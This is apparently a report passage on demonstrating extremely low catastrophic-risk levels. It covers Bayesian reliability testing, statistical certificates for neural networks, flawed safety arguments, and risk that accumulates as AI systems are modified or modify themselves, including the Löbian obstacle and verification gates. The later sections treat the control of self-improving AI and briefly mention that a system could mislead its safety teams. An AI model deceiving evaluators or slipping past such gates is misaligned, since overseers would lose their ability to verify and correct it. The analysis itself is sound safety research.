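An assessor who starts with no information gains little from this. Littlewood and Strigini show that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then:

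t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that runs for 1,000 hours without failure in a test therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. An assessor could give it even odds of lasting a million hours only if they already believed the odds were close to that before the test began.

A developer's track record has the same weakness. An assessor may know nothing about a method except that it has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n attempts. The chance that the next system will also be reliable enough is then (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, this is only about 92%, even if the new system resembles the old ones.

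Stronger prior beliefs would help, but few assessors could defend a complete set of probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the worst result from all the priors that fit them, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

Bishop and colleagues start with an assessor who is 99% confident that the failure probability is no more than some value y. In the worst case before testing, the failure probability is exactly y if the assessor is right, and the system always fails if the assessor is wrong. Write x for the assessor's doubt, here 1%. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most:

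x + y − xy

With y at 0.0005, this comes to about 0.0105, almost all of it from the 1% doubt. Before testing, an assessor can never use a failure probability below x, however small y is.

Testing reduces the doubt quickly, because a very unreliable system would soon fail. After 50 failure-free demands, the worst-case figure drops from 0.0105 to 0.00057. Without the prior belief, the same 50 demands would only rule out failure probabilities above about 6% at 95% confidence. Nearly all the strength of the claim therefore comes from the assessor's prior belief, and a regulator would have to accept the reasons for it.

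No amount of further testing brings the figure below y. The assessor never said how likely smaller values were, so the method uses the worst case, which puts no probability below y. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the assessor could avoid this limit by giving some probability to the system being perfect, meaning that it never fails. Confidence in perfection then approaches 100% as failure-free demands accumulate.

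Their calculation makes this look easier than it is because it assumes that an imperfect system within the claimed limit still has a failure probability of exactly y. After n demands without a failure, a more worrying possibility is a flaw that shows up about once in n demands, which is rare enough to have stayed hidden but common enough to matter. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a more general solution that allows for such flaws.

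Under that solution, an assessor who starts with a 10% belief in perfection, and knows nothing else, needs about 1.1 billion failure-free demands to meet a target of 10^-9. One who starts with a 90% belief needs about 39 million. Both are fewer than the 3 billion in the table, although they support a slightly different claim, namely a single probability of failure on the next demand. A target ten times stricter would still require ten times as many demands.

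A short program with simple functions and a formal proof could plausibly be perfect. That is much less plausible for a large neural network that performs open-ended tasks, since its developers expect it to make mistakes. An assessor could still hope that the network never makes one particular catastrophic mistake, but would need some reason for assigning a probability to that outcome.

Conservative Bayesian inference is also cautious only about the beliefs the assessor leaves unstated. Salako and Muhammad describe its conservatism as "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. The basic version assumes realistic tests, a perfect judge of test results and independent trials. Even slight correlation between failures can matter a great deal, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability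 Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring it could produce dangerously optimistic claims. Newer versions let the assessor include doubts about independence, but the same test results then support a weaker claim.

### A certificate for neural networks

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using statistical tests to certify neural networks. A public authority chooses the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions the certificate will cover. The developer then has to show that the system's failure rate within that range is no higher than δ. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights, so an outside body could repeat it.

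Their main example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The measurement works like this:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and make many randomly altered copies, for example with glare or sensor noise.
2. For each copy, record how much confidence the network gives to its highest-scoring wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and rescale them if they don't.
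4. Use the curve to calculate how often a score would cross the threshold for a failure.
5. Repeat this for many images, average the results, and add a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for how far a sample average may lie from the true one.

The fourth step lets a tester estimate very small probabilities from modest samples. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a tester can locate that point without seeing a failure. But a sample of 1,000 scores contains almost no information about events that far out. Suppose one altered image in a million triggers a separate fault. A sample of 1,000 altered images would miss the fault 99.9% of the time, and the scores could look normal. Levy and Perl themselves warn that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

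A different problem with the fifth step is the number of samples it needs. Levy and Perl use 10^-9 per operating hour as the target for the braking system. They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the number. For a margin of t at confidence 1 − α, the inequality requires ln(1/α) / (2t²) samples. Certifying a failure probability of 10^-9 requires a margin no larger than 10^-9, even if the estimated probability is zero. At 99% confidence, that takes about 2.3 × 10^18 images, or roughly 73,000 years of processing at a million images a second.

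This is about 500 million times as many as counting failure-free trials requires for the same probability. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that failures are rare, so it suits a tolerance of 1% much better than one of 10^-9. At 1%, the same calculation gives about 23,000 images.

The bound holds only if the scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after rescaling, and the sampled images represent the conditions the certificate covers. The alterations must also be random, so the certificate does not cover a deliberate search for an image that fools the network. Nor does it cover conditions outside the agreed range, and developers must repeat the test after any material update. The procedure starts from images the network already classifies correctly, so the score leaves out the network's mistakes on unaltered images.

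In some checks on networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, the underlying method's estimates were within 1% of the true values. That accuracy is useful for a tolerance of several percent, but it cannot support a claim that a risk is one in a billion. The braking example is a proof of concept, with no measurements from a real vehicle.

Language models are harder to certify in this way. When researchers introduced random typing errors into text, the scores often failed the test for normality. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact values in the two cases they checked, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the certificate to conditions in which the scores are normally distributed, which would leave some of the model's real uses uncertified.

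### When the argument is wrong

Every method so far depends on assumptions, and the assumptions may be false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula from the first section allows for this. It gives P(X), the overall probability of a catastrophe, by counting both the risk if the safety argument is sound and the risk if it is wrong. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 10^-9. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and if it is wrong, the catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening. Then:

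P(X) = (10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-2 × 10^-3) ≈ 10^-5

The risk is about 10,000 times the developer's figure. If the developer ran a thousand times as many tests and reduced the first term to 10^-12, the total risk would still be about 10^-5. Further testing helps only if it makes the argument less likely to be wrong, or makes a catastrophe less likely if the argument is wrong.

If nobody can defend the 1 in 100 figure, the demonstrable bound is higher still. Littlewood and Strigini note that designers who rely on an assumption about how components fail can get a conservative estimate by supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. In this example, that would raise the bound to about 1 in 1,000.

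To judge whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is reasonable, Ord and colleagues looked at how often scientists make mistakes. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

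These rates are only a rough guide. Most rounding errors don't change a conclusion, and a safety case for a dangerous system would probably receive more scrutiny than an ordinary paper. But the safety case might also be longer. An influential argument for the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The argument's estimate of the risk of destroying the Earth was less than 2 in a billion per year.

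The collider's safety argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's own survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the problem after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument still found the risk to be tiny, but nobody knew the flaw was harmless while the collider's operation relied on the original safety report.

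The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had a worse outcome. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the device produced 15. As Ord and colleagues describe it, the designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. More careful arithmetic with the same model could not have predicted the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

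Ord and colleagues distinguish this kind of mistake from two others. One is an error in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The other is an error in the background theory. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside it. Checking the calculation can catch the first error, but an unknown physical process may not occur to anyone. If AI systems have important undiscovered properties, a safety case could fail in the same way as Kelvin's estimate.

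When an argument puts a risk at a moderate level, doubt about the argument could just as easily lower the estimate as raise it. But if a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, the true figure could be much higher but barely any lower, so doubt can practically only raise the estimate. The same applies to an even smaller figure reported in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In spoken remarks, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^-40.

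Another objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to the end of the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer is less reassuring for advanced AI, because people have proposed specific ways it could cause a catastrophe, and the risks of building it and of not building it need not be equal.

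### When a second argument helps

In the example above, a second, independent argument as reliable as the first would cut the risk due to faulty arguments from 10^-5 to 10^-8.

The benefit shrinks quickly when the arguments tend to fail together. This can happen even if the arguments share no premise and different people develop them separately. Suppose one problem in a hundred is unusually hard, and each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong on hard problems and is always right on the others. Each argument is still wrong 1 time in 1,000 overall. But both are wrong on 1 in 100 hard problems, or 1 time in 10,000 overall, which is a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent.

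Littlewood and Strigini argue that separately written programs fail together partly because some inputs are more difficult than others. When one program fails on an input, the input is probably a difficult one, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too. Safety arguments about the same AI system could easily have this problem, because a system that misleads one team may also mislead another.

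Shared assumptions set a harder limit. Two sets of tests from different companies might both rely on the assumption that a model behaves in use as it does under test. If that is false, both may fail at once, and a third set that relies on it would add little. Physically disconnecting the model from dangerous equipment doesn't depend on that assumption, so it would probably reduce the risk more, even if engineers were less sure that the disconnection would hold.

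The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach against the danger of black holes. Physicists first argued that, according to several theories, any black hole the collider made would quickly disappear. If one lasted, they argued, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, so the planet's survival would be evidence against the danger. If lasting black holes had no charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe. This last argument relies on observations of stars, so an error in the theory of how black holes disappear would not defeat it.

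Ord and colleagues thought the combined case was much stronger than any of its parts, but not strong enough to settle the question. For illustration, they supposed society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance that the case was wrong and disaster followed would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for such a low figure.

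Faulty arguments therefore create an assurance floor only when developers run out of ways to check their assumptions or add arguments that don't rely on them. Until then, developers can still lower the bound, but by doing this work rather than running more trials. If the best available arguments leave a risk of 10^-5, developers can't meet a tolerance of 10^-9, but they can meet one of 10^-3 with only a few thousand failure-free trials, provided they can test for the harm at all.

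## What changes when a system is modified again and again?

The evidence so far concerns one system at one moment. But developers retrain their systems, give them new tools and adapt them for new uses, and a sufficiently capable AI might redesign itself. A standard that limits the risk of each change can still permit a series of changes whose combined risk is very high.

### How risk builds up

Suppose each modification has a probability δ of causing a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through N modifications safely is (1 − δ)^N, so the total risk is:

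1 − (1 − δ)^N

If δ is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 1% after 10 modifications and 63% after 1,000. A regulator who wants to keep the total below 1% over 1,000 modifications has to limit the risk of each one to about 1 in 100,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a failure for each modification, or 300 million in total. An AI that made a billion small changes to itself would have to keep the risk of each change to no more than 1 in 100 billion to meet the same limit.

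If the modifications never end, no fixed δ above zero is low enough, because (1 − δ)^N shrinks towards zero as N grows. The risk per step has to keep falling. Write δₙ for the risk of the nth modification. The chance of surviving them all is:

(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃)…

For small risks, the logarithm of this product is roughly minus the sum of the risks. So if no single step is certain to fail, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the risks have a finite sum.

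For example, let δₙ = 0.01/n², so that the first modification has a 1% risk, the second 0.25% and the third 0.11%. These risks add up to about 1.645%, and the chance of a catastrophe over endless modifications is about 1.64%. But if δₙ = 0.01/n, the risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. With δₙ = 0.01/n, the total risk is still only about 13% after a million modifications and reaches 50% after roughly 10^30. A finite sum doesn't guarantee safety either, since risks that add up to 3 leave at most a 5% chance of survival. For any real project, the total risk over the steps people expect to take matters more than the limit over infinitely many steps.

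The 0.01/n² schedule also requires more testing with each modification. By the 1,000th, the permitted risk is 1 in 100 million, which takes about 300 million failure-free trials to demonstrate for that modification alone. If nobody can demonstrate a risk below 1 in 10,000 for any modification, a total tolerance of 1% is used up after about 100 modifications.

That calculation assumes each modification adds a separate risk. Suppose instead that the whole 1 in 10,000 comes from doubt about one premise, such as whether a method of containing the AI works. The premise is either true or false for the whole series, so it contributes 1 in 10,000 only once, however many modifications rely on it. Sharing an assumption therefore keeps the total risk down here, although it limits what several arguments can establish about a single system.

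### The Löbian obstacle

Risk would not build up if each version of a system could prove that the next was safe. Gumbau Mezquita's argument about self-modification was about what an outside algorithm can decide. Another difficulty arises when the system must produce the proof itself.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled self-modification with agents that approve building successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals. The design then repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

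Consider an agent that reasons in a formal system T, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, and acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because it is building the successor to find actions it hasn't thought of. Instead it has to prove a general claim in T:

For every action b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

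Although the agent already acts on whatever T proves, it can't establish the general claim that any action T proves safe is safe, if T is reliable. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T also proves S itself. An agent that established the general claim could therefore prove that every action was safe, including disastrous ones. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents the agent from giving its successor blanket approval.

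The agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T+ be T with an extra axiom that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T+ can approve a successor that uses T. Adding more axioms of this kind allows more generations, but each generation has to reason in a weaker system than its parent. A chain that starts with ten extra axioms ends after ten generations.

An outside regulator does not face this problem. Engineers who accept T+ can approve one system after another that reasons in T, as long as they do the approving themselves. A parent agent could also check a proof of each action before its successor takes it, much as Tegmark's short program would check proofs about code. But this would lose much of the speed that made the successor worth building.

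### Trusting a successor with high probability

Another response is to stop demanding certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. But Armstrong had not shown that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used probability to weaken a related restriction. Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Christiano and colleagues asked whether it could at least describe its own probabilities. They proved that there is a coherent way to assign probabilities to sentences so that whenever a sentence's probability lies strictly between a and b, the statement that it lies between a and b has probability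 1. A reasoner that assigns probabilities this way knows them to any desired precision but never exactly, and this gap is enough to avoid contradiction.

The proof shows only that the assignment exists. No algorithm can compute it, so no machine could use it to decide whether to trust a successor.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an algorithm called logical induction, which sets probabilities for mathematical statements as if they were prices in a market. No trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. The researchers proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its own future judgement. On the supposition that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives the statement a probability of roughly 90% or more.

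These guarantees hold in the limit, so the reasoner could be badly wrong for a very long time. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Even if it were fast, trusting a successor's beliefs about mathematics would not establish that the successor had safe goals.

Demski and colleagues extend the work from beliefs to decisions. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. They consider several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence.

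Probabilistic trust also brings back accumulating risk. If each generation has a 99% chance of producing a sound successor, the chance that 100 generations in a row are sound is only about 37%. For an endless chain to have any chance of staying sound, the probability of failure at each generation must shrink fast enough that the sum of these probabilities is finite. Logical induction gives no general guarantee of how quickly its errors shrink.

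### How much improvement can an imperfect check allow?

Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that keeping the total risk low can almost halt improvement. The paper is a single-author preprint, so its claims need more caution than the standard mathematics it uses.

Scrivens imagines a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters. A quick check, which he calls a gate, accepts or rejects each proposal. Let fₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and aₙ the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. He asks for two things:

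1. The sum of all the fₙ is finite, so that there is some chance of never accepting an unsafe change.
2. The sum of all the aₙ is infinite, so that safe improvements never dry up.

A gate that rejected everything would meet the condition on risk but not the one on improvement. At one point Scrivens says a finite sum of fₙ makes the system "almost surely safe". This is an overstatement, because the chance of never accepting an unsafe change could be well below 100%.

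Meeting both conditions is hard because safe and unsafe proposals can look alike to the gate. A stricter gate rejects more of both. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to show that:

aₙ ≤ C · fₙ^β

β is below 1, and C depends on how different safe and unsafe proposals look. If the gate's scores for each group follow a bell curve, with averages one standard deviation apart, one valid choice is C ≈ 2.72 and β = 2/3. With these values, a gate that accepts one in a million unsafe proposals can accept at most about 2.7 in 10,000 safe ones.

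If fₙ follows the earlier 0.01/n² schedule, the inequality limits the sum of all the aₙ to about 0.45. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would therefore accept fewer than one proposal on average over an endless run. Scrivens proves that, under mild conditions on the two groups, the sum of the aₙ is finite whenever fₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1.

The proof does not cover schedules such as 1/(n ln² n), which has a finite sum but falls more slowly than any of those powers. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible gate might meet both conditions under such a schedule. It does with two bell curves, so the theorem doesn't establish that bounded risk and endless improvement are always incompatible.

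### What happens with a finite risk budget

A second theorem applies to a finite number of proposals, N. Let B be the risk budget, meaning the sum of the fₙ over all N proposals, and let Δ be the distance between the averages of the two bell curves, in standard deviations. The most that any gate can achieve is:

U* = N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. U* is the largest possible sum of the aₙ, which is the expected number of accepted improvements if every proposal is safe.

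When N = 1 million, B = 1 and Δ = 1, the best option is to divide the budget evenly, which allows a one-in-a-million chance of accepting each unsafe proposal. The pass mark must therefore be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average score of unsafe proposals. Safe proposals score one standard deviation higher on average, which is still 3.75 standard deviations below the pass mark, so only about 87 in a million pass.

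The table shows how the limit changes with a tighter budget.

| Risk budget B | Chance of accepting at least one unsafe change, if every proposal is unsafe | Limit on accepted improvements, if every proposal is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 87 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 13 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

B = 1 means that a gate faced with a million unsafe proposals would let one through on average. If half the proposals were safe and half unsafe, the gate would let through at most 44 improvements, with about a 39% chance of also letting through at least one unsafe change. That risk might be tolerable if an unsafe change would only crash a website, but it would be reckless if one could kill millions of people.

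With a budget of 0.001, the limit would reach one accepted improvement only after about 10 billion proposals. But the limit keeps rising as N grows, so even in this model improvement becomes extremely slow without reaching a permanent ceiling. With B = 1, the limit is about 9 accepted improvements after 100 proposals, 33 after 10,000 and 87 after a million.

The limit also depends heavily on Δ. If the curves were five standard deviations apart, the same formula would allow about 600,000 improvements at B = 1 and 160,000 at B = 0.001. A developer can increase Δ by collecting more evidence about each proposal. If one test separates the groups by one standard deviation, 25 equally good tests with independent errors separate them by five. Real tests would probably share some errors, so the gain would be smaller. Still, a developer who finds the limit too strict could do more testing instead of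 accepting more risk.

Scrivens reports much smaller separations, between 0.059 and 0.091, in three simulated robots. At 0.09, the limit for a million proposals and B = 1 would be about 1.6. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a companion preprint, describes these experiments in detail. In the main experiment, 18 versions of a gate judged changes to a small neural network that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. None of them combined bounded risk with continuing improvement. One gate accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, so it was barely better than guessing.

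Most of these gates used only the network's 240 parameters, or 13 summary statistics such as their average, and had no data on how the robot moved, so it isn't surprising that they performed poorly. When Scrivens gave three other gates full simulation results, two made no false acceptances in 200 steps. He doesn't count this as escaping the limit because the full simulation takes much more computation than a quick check. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a powerful AI could reasonably pay for the full simulation.

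### The claimed escape

Scrivens argues that sound verification avoids the limit altogether. His method starts with a system that somebody has already verified as safe, and treats its parameters as the coordinates of a point. The check then works as follows:

1. Measure the safety margin m, such as the shortest distance between a robot and any obstacle on a set of test journeys.
2. Find a number L such that moving the parameters by a distance x never changes the robot's path by more than L times x.
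3. Accept a modification only if the new parameters are less than m/L away from the original ones.

The modified robot's path then differs from the verified path by less than m, so the robot can't hit an obstacle on any of those journeys. If L is correct, every modification inside this ball is safe and the gate never accepts an unsafe one.

For the 240-parameter network, m was 0.326 and Scrivens's cautious estimate of L was 44.57, which gave a radius of about 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, all of them safe. But these changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones he used to test the other gates, and this gate would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting each of the larger changes. Scrivens contrasts 87 improvements with around 500,000 for the ball, but he counts only accepted changes and doesn't consider how much each one improves the system.

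The two kinds of gate also differ less than he suggests. The ball check is a yes-or-no rule, and his impossibility theorem is supposed to cover every such rule. The theorem doesn't apply to the ball check because it assumes that unsafe proposals can occur wherever safe ones do, and the ball contains no unsafe proposals. A trained classifier that scored proposals by their distance from the verified system could avoid the theorem in the same way. Whether a gate can avoid it depends on whether anyone can identify a region that contains only safe changes.

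Scrivens also tested the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. He changed only a small add-on with 147,456 parameters. He counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after the initial training. All 50 changes he sampled inside the ball met this condition. He calculated that the gate would accept 35% of safe changes.

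Fifty successes can't rule out a failure rate of a few percent, so the claim of zero false acceptances depends on L. Scrivens estimated L by trying 100 random directions and multiplying the steepest change by five. In 147,456 dimensions, those directions could easily miss a much steeper one. His formula would have given a radius of about 97, but he capped it at 2.53, so the 50 samples covered only a small part of the region the formula would have allowed. A model can also predict text well while giving dangerous advice.

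The companion paper also describes an experiment closer to a real safety test, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Scrivens trained the model for 200 steps and checked its behaviour with ten harmful prompts. Of those steps, 158 fell within the ball and needed no new check, and the model passed all 42 checks on the rest. With 50 prompts instead of ten, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final version was unsafe by the stricter test. The ball's guarantee can therefore be no more reliable than the test used to verify the system at its centre.

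For networks with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens could use a mathematical bound on L instead of an estimate. This made the guarantee firmer, but at the largest size the safe radius was more than 700 times smaller. Calculating a useful bound for a large language model remains an open problem.

A single ball allows only limited change, so Scrivens proposes moving to its edge, verifying the system there and drawing a new ball. In a simulated robot arm with no obstacles, the safety margin grew from 2.9 to 5.6 over ten rounds, which left more room for each new change. When he added obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 in a typical run, and the arm almost stopped improving after the fifth round. In one of five such runs, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks, though it was supposed to accept none.

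A safety-verification ceiling could appear in the same way if making an AI more capable uses up its safety margin. Even if the margin keeps growing, someone still has to verify the system at the centre of each new ball. If each verification has a 1 in 10,000 chance of approving an unsafe system, the chance of at least one such error over 1,000 rounds is about 9.5%.

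## How do regulated industries approve what they cannot prove safe?

For decades, regulators have approved aircraft and nuclear reactors with safety targets that nobody can confirm by testing alone, because they accept other evidence as well. American food law took the opposite approach in 1958, when it banned cancer-causing substances from food at any level of risk. Congress later lifted part of the ban by changing the standard.

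### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grades each way an aircraft's systems can fail by how bad the effects would be. The worse the effects, the less often the failure may happen. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
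| Minor | A little more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, a few serious injuries or deaths | about 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | about 10^-9 or less |

The limit is approximate, and the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit in a calculation for a catastrophic failure.

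The figure of 10^-9 goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours. They guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of these, so all such causes together should produce less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against a combined total was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

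10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9

The limit therefore comes from a rough accident rate, a rough percentage and a round number of possible catastrophic failures. The regulators based it on how safe flying already was, not on a theory of how much risk passengers should accept. If an aircraft had 300 possible catastrophic failures instead of 100, the total risk could be three times what the regulators intended even though each failure met the limit.

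### How an aircraft meets the target

Engineers begin by listing what each system does and what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. For each serious outcome, they work backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. They then calculate the probability of each combination from the failure rates of the parts.

Aircraft manufacturers can estimate the probability of a very rare failure without observing it, by combining the failure probabilities of separate parts. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and a second part fails once in a million flight hours. If a catastrophe requires both, and they are independent, its probability is 10^-9 per flight hour. Airlines and manufacturers can collect enough data on each part separately, without running the aircraft for a billion hours.

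Multiplying the two failure probabilities gives the wrong answer if one event can cause both failures. Engineers therefore look for shared causes, such as a burst tyre that cuts two hydraulic lines or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines. The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. It allows narrow exceptions, for instance when the physics makes the failure wholly implausible. The rule gives some protection when an engineer's estimate of a failure rate is badly wrong.

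Software doesn't fit this scheme, because it doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) acknowledged that it wasn't feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors left in a program after design and testing, and referred manufacturers to a prescribed development process instead. The fourth and current version of that process, DO-178C, sets stricter requirements for software that could do more harm. If the software could cause a catastrophe, developers must meet 71 objectives. For example, they must trace the code back to written requirements and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

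Meeting all 71 objectives doesn't produce a failure probability for the software, and testing can't establish one near 10^-9 either. The calculated failure probability for an aircraft therefore covers only hardware failures.

The FAA doesn't require numerical risk estimates in some other cases either. Evacuations can unfold in so many ways that the agency has not been able to define scenarios for calculating the risk from some escape equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It also doesn't expect manufacturers to calculate how often pilots will make mistakes. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response doesn't overload the crew, manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the crew will respond correctly.

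The FAA may not accept a manufacturer's calculation that a failure meets the 10^-9 limit if experience suggests that the failure does happen. The agency says it has kept the Concorde numbers because fail-safe design and a mixture of numerical and other guidance have achieved acceptable safety in service. This is good evidence that the whole approach works for aircraft broadly like those already flying, but much weaker evidence that the calculated probability of any one failure is correct.

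### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes less than five months apart showed how an assumption about pilots could invalidate the safety analysis. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019. All 346 people aboard the two flights died.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added a program called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a sensor measuring the angle at which the wing met the air, and one falsely high reading was enough to activate it. If the pilots corrected the aircraft and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

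*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that Boeing graded an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. It had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controls, as MCAS would have. But the test didn't reproduce the sensor fault, which in a real aircraft also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

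On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots countered all but the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required, but the flight data suggest that it later came back on. A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They eventually switched off the motor and landed safely, but the NTSB found that their response hadn't matched Boeing's assumptions either.

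The grading determined which safety requirements applied. A major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on catastrophic single failures doesn't apply to it. If crews failed to recover from such a failure one time in ten, the aircraft would crash from this cause about once in a million flight hours, which is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. A better test of pilots might have revealed the problem, but more precise data on the sensor would not have. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

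Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), notes that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the aircraft complied with the regulations. It concludes that two crashes of a compliant aircraft were clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed regulatory system. But it also blames commercial pressure, Boeing's lack of openness and weak FAA oversight, which better rules alone would not have fixed.

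Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it no longer relied on a single sensor. The FAA's 2024 guidance also puts more emphasis on documenting how systems fail and how long pilots take to respond.

### What counts as an acceptable nuclear risk

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, was one of the first to try using evidence to work out an acceptable level of risk. In a 1969 paper he compared the death rates of activities that people already accepted. He estimated that people would tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk from an activity they chose, such as skiing, as from one imposed on them with a similar benefit.

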